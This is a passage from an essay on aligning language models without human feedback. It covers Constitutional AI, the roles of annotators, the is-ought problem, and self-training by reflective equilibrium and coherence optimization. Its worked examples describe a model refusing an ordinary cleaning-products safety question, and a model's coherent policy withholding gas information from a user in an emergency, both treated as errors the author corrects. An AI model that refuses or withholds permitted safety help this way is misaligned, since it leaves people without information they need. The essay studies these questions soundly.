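so the reversed planner with the reversed wants produces the same behavior. As a computer program, it needs only two extra minus signs, which makes it about as simple as the original. Explanations of the habit kind are among the simplest of all. The explanation that most people would find sensible is probably longer, since it has to describe all of a person's biases, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. Their results also depend on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, because one could always invent a language that gives the sensible explanation the shortest name.

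The observer needs a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned from observation. Even a weak one, such as that people get what they want more often than chance would predict, rules out the malicious helpline worker. But we still can't tell whether the remaining worker cares about customers or about lawsuits, and those two motives lead to different answers in new cases.

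People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. A pretrained model was trained on many texts in which people make these judgments and can imitate them, so the theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it first appears. The theorem applies to human feedback as much as to contrast pairs, because a rater's click is also behavior, and developers have to assume that raters mostly choose what they think is better.

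### From what people approve of to what a model should do

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem. David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that describe only what is. Knight likewise holds, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, that moral principles can't be derived from morally neutral facts, so we have to justify them by appealing to human judgment of some kind.

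Suppose a pretrained model contains complete information about what everybody thinks about the question on mixing cleaning products, and 70 per cent of people would approve of an answer with a warning. To conclude that the model should give that answer, we need another premise, such as "the model should do what most people approve of". That premise is itself a standard of conduct. Someone else might say that the model should follow toxicologists, the parents of small children, or the company that runs it. We could ask how many people approve of each standard, but we would need another premise to choose a standard from the results.

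A developer's intention is an ordinary fact about the developer. One clear sentence can convey it, and a model can understand that sentence without a moral theory. Hume's problem arises only when we ask whether the developer's standard is right. Contrast pairs can't answer that question, however clear the principle text is. If the text is vague, they can't establish what the developer intends either.

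Young proposes a different way around the problem. In mathematics, a model can check an answer against something outside itself, but Young says that values have no external ground truth and that the correct answer is the one pretraining has encoded in the model. Young also argues, however, that pretraining encodes hostile values, which an adverse constitution can activate. So being encoded in the model can't be what makes a value correct, and we need some other reason to prefer one encoded value to another.

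### Extension, evidence and authority

Human feedback raises a similar question about why annotators' choices between two responses should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about a fact or a community's views, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. The roles differ most clearly when annotators and designers disagree.

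| Role of the annotators | Whose or what standard counts | What designers should do when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own | Overrule the annotators |
| Evidence about facts | The facts | Reconsider their own belief |
| Evidence about a community | The community's views | Treat the answers as a sample of those views |
| Authority | The annotators', as representatives | Accept the decision, within limits |

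Each role calls for a different procedure. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. That is reasonable under the extension model, but under the authority model it would be like dismissing legislators for voting the wrong way. Coyne therefore considers mixing authority and extension inconsistent. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury, whose verdict counts both because it tends to be right and because of how the court chose the jurors.

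Coyne reads Constitutional AI as a mixture of two sources. Designers extend their own preferences by writing the principles, and the model decides which response a principle favors using evidence from its pretraining text about what the words mean and how people apply them. This evidence might reflect independent moral thinking, a community's standards, or some of each. Coyne notes that such a mixture often wouldn't be coherent with human annotators. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, so the model extends that group's judgment instead of the designers'.

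Contrast pairs can also be read in more than one way. Suppose a developer writes "harmless response", expecting answers with a warning, and the trained model refuses a question about cleaning products. If the model's job was to extend the developer's standard to new cases, the refusal is a mistake the developer should correct. If the model's outputs are evidence about how people use the word "harmless", the developer has learned that the word was a poor choice and should find a better one. If the model had authority over what counts as harmless, the developer would have to accept the refusal. The pairs, the loss and the resulting weights are identical in all three cases, so the training can't show which reading is right.

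Authority is the least plausible of the three. On Coyne's account, annotators can acquire it if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. A base model's training text is not a representative sample of any population. Anthropic doesn't hand over the final decision either. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that the current constitution for Claude makes the company's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority.

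Coyne recommends choosing a role separately for each kind of question. Designers can decide on a model's tone themselves, but setting the correct dose of a medicine requires evidence, and settling political controversies requires public authority. The right role depends on whether an independent standard exists and what it consists of, which Coyne calls "effectively a metaethical question". Designers have to answer that question before they can know what a model's judgments are worth.

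Confusion about the roles can also obscure who is responsible for the results. Coyne warns that designers might claim to defer to independent annotators while keeping control, and so appear less responsible than they are. Calling a model "self-aligned" could have the same effect if it draws attention away from whoever wrote the prompts.

### The reply from reflective equilibrium

A model may be able to do more than apply the standard it receives. People rarely begin with a complete standard. They improve the one they have by thinking about cases, and perhaps a model can work through some of those cases for them.

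Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described a version of it for the rules of logic, and John Rawls named it and applied it to justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as working back and forth between judgments about particular cases and the principles we believe govern them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise one or the other until they fit. Rawls added a step called wide reflective equilibrium, in which we also compare our principles with rival theories and the arguments for them. He thought we might give up a judgment once we saw the principle behind it, even if the two fit perfectly.

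A model could apply a principle text to thousands of cases, find where its parts conflict, and propose revisions. Some of the model's conclusions might surprise the text's author, who would still accept them on reflection. We would naturally say that the author has learned something about right conduct, and that the model found it.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* connects this idea with self-training. Its method changes a model's answers one at a time, taking all the others into account, until they are jointly as probable as possible. In the paper's example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to using mayonnaise for both burgers and fries. It divides the other 0.7 equally among four combinations, with either mustard or something else on the burger and either ketchup or something else on the fries. For each food alone, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 and both alternatives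 have 0.35. Yet mayonnaise for both is the most probable combination, at 0.3 against 0.175 for any other. Considering the foods together therefore leads to a choice the model would not have made for either alone.

The method can produce unexpected judgments in this way, but the paper's guarantee of accuracy holds only if the pretrained model is a good approximation of whatever process generates the right answers. For questions of conduct, the model must therefore already come close to the standard it is supposed to find.

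### When the author disagrees

Suppose an author gives a model two principles, "tell people what they need to know to stay safe" and "do not explain how to make toxic gas". One user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Another has just mixed two products, has stinging eyes, and asks what is happening. Naming the products and the gas follows the first principle but breaks the second, because it also explains how to make the gas. The table gives invented probabilities for the model's combined policy.

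| | Emergency: name the gas | Emergency: only say to leave and call for help |
|---|---|---|
| General question: name the products | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| General question: don't name them | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If it considered each case separately, the model would name the products in answer to the general question (probability 0.55) and only tell the user to leave in the emergency (0.60). Together these answers make an odd policy, since the model would give the information to someone who is curious but withhold it from someone in danger. The most coherent policy (0.40) withholds it from both. Reflection has changed the model's answer to the general question and made its policy consistent.

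The author objects to the result because people need to know which products not to mix, and the toxic gas principle was meant to apply to people who want to make a weapon. The author prefers to give the information in both cases. That policy is just as consistent, and the model rated it nearly as probable, at 0.35. Neither the two principles nor consistency determines which policy is right. The model's small preference for withholding came from its pretraining text.

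The model's conclusion adds no new normative information. Before the author objects, an observer who knows the base model and the two principles might think the author is equally likely to want either policy, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The model would have reached the same conclusion whichever policy the author wanted, so its conclusion doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The author's objection removes all of it. If the author had instead said, "I hadn't thought of that, but you're right", that would also have removed it, and the information would still have come from the author.

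Other unforeseen judgments, like the earlier warning about bleach and acid, may surprise the author but add no new commitment, because they follow directly from what the author has already said. They are another example of the scandal of deduction. When principles conflict, however, deciding which one gives way is a new commitment, and it matters who makes it. In the original method, the person reflecting makes it by revising whatever seems least likely to be correct to them, according to the article *Reflective Equilibrium* on Encyclopedia.com.

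The model's work still helped the author, because it found a conflict the author hadn't noticed and turned it into a question with a short answer. The author can now add an exception for ordinary safety warnings, and the improved text will settle many other cases. But somebody has to ask the author and change the text. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that Constitutional AI falls short of wide reflective equilibrium where its principles can't be revised, because then only the judgments about cases can change.

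A defender of feedback-free training could answer that authors want a model to follow the conclusions they would reach after careful reflection, rather than their first thoughts, and that a model that knows enough about people might work out those conclusions in advance. This is a serious point, because it would make part of the problem computational again. How large a part depends on how far an author's starting point determines the author's conclusions. Rawls did not assume that reflection leads everybody to the same equilibrium, or that it ever ends. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, remark that philosophers have rarely tried to state the method formally, so there is no agreed procedure for a model to run. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the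 questions. The author in the example might have accepted the model's policy after reading about a poisoning, and rejected it after talking to a worried parent. In such a case, the author has to do the reflecting, and once the author reports the result, the training is no longer feedback-free.
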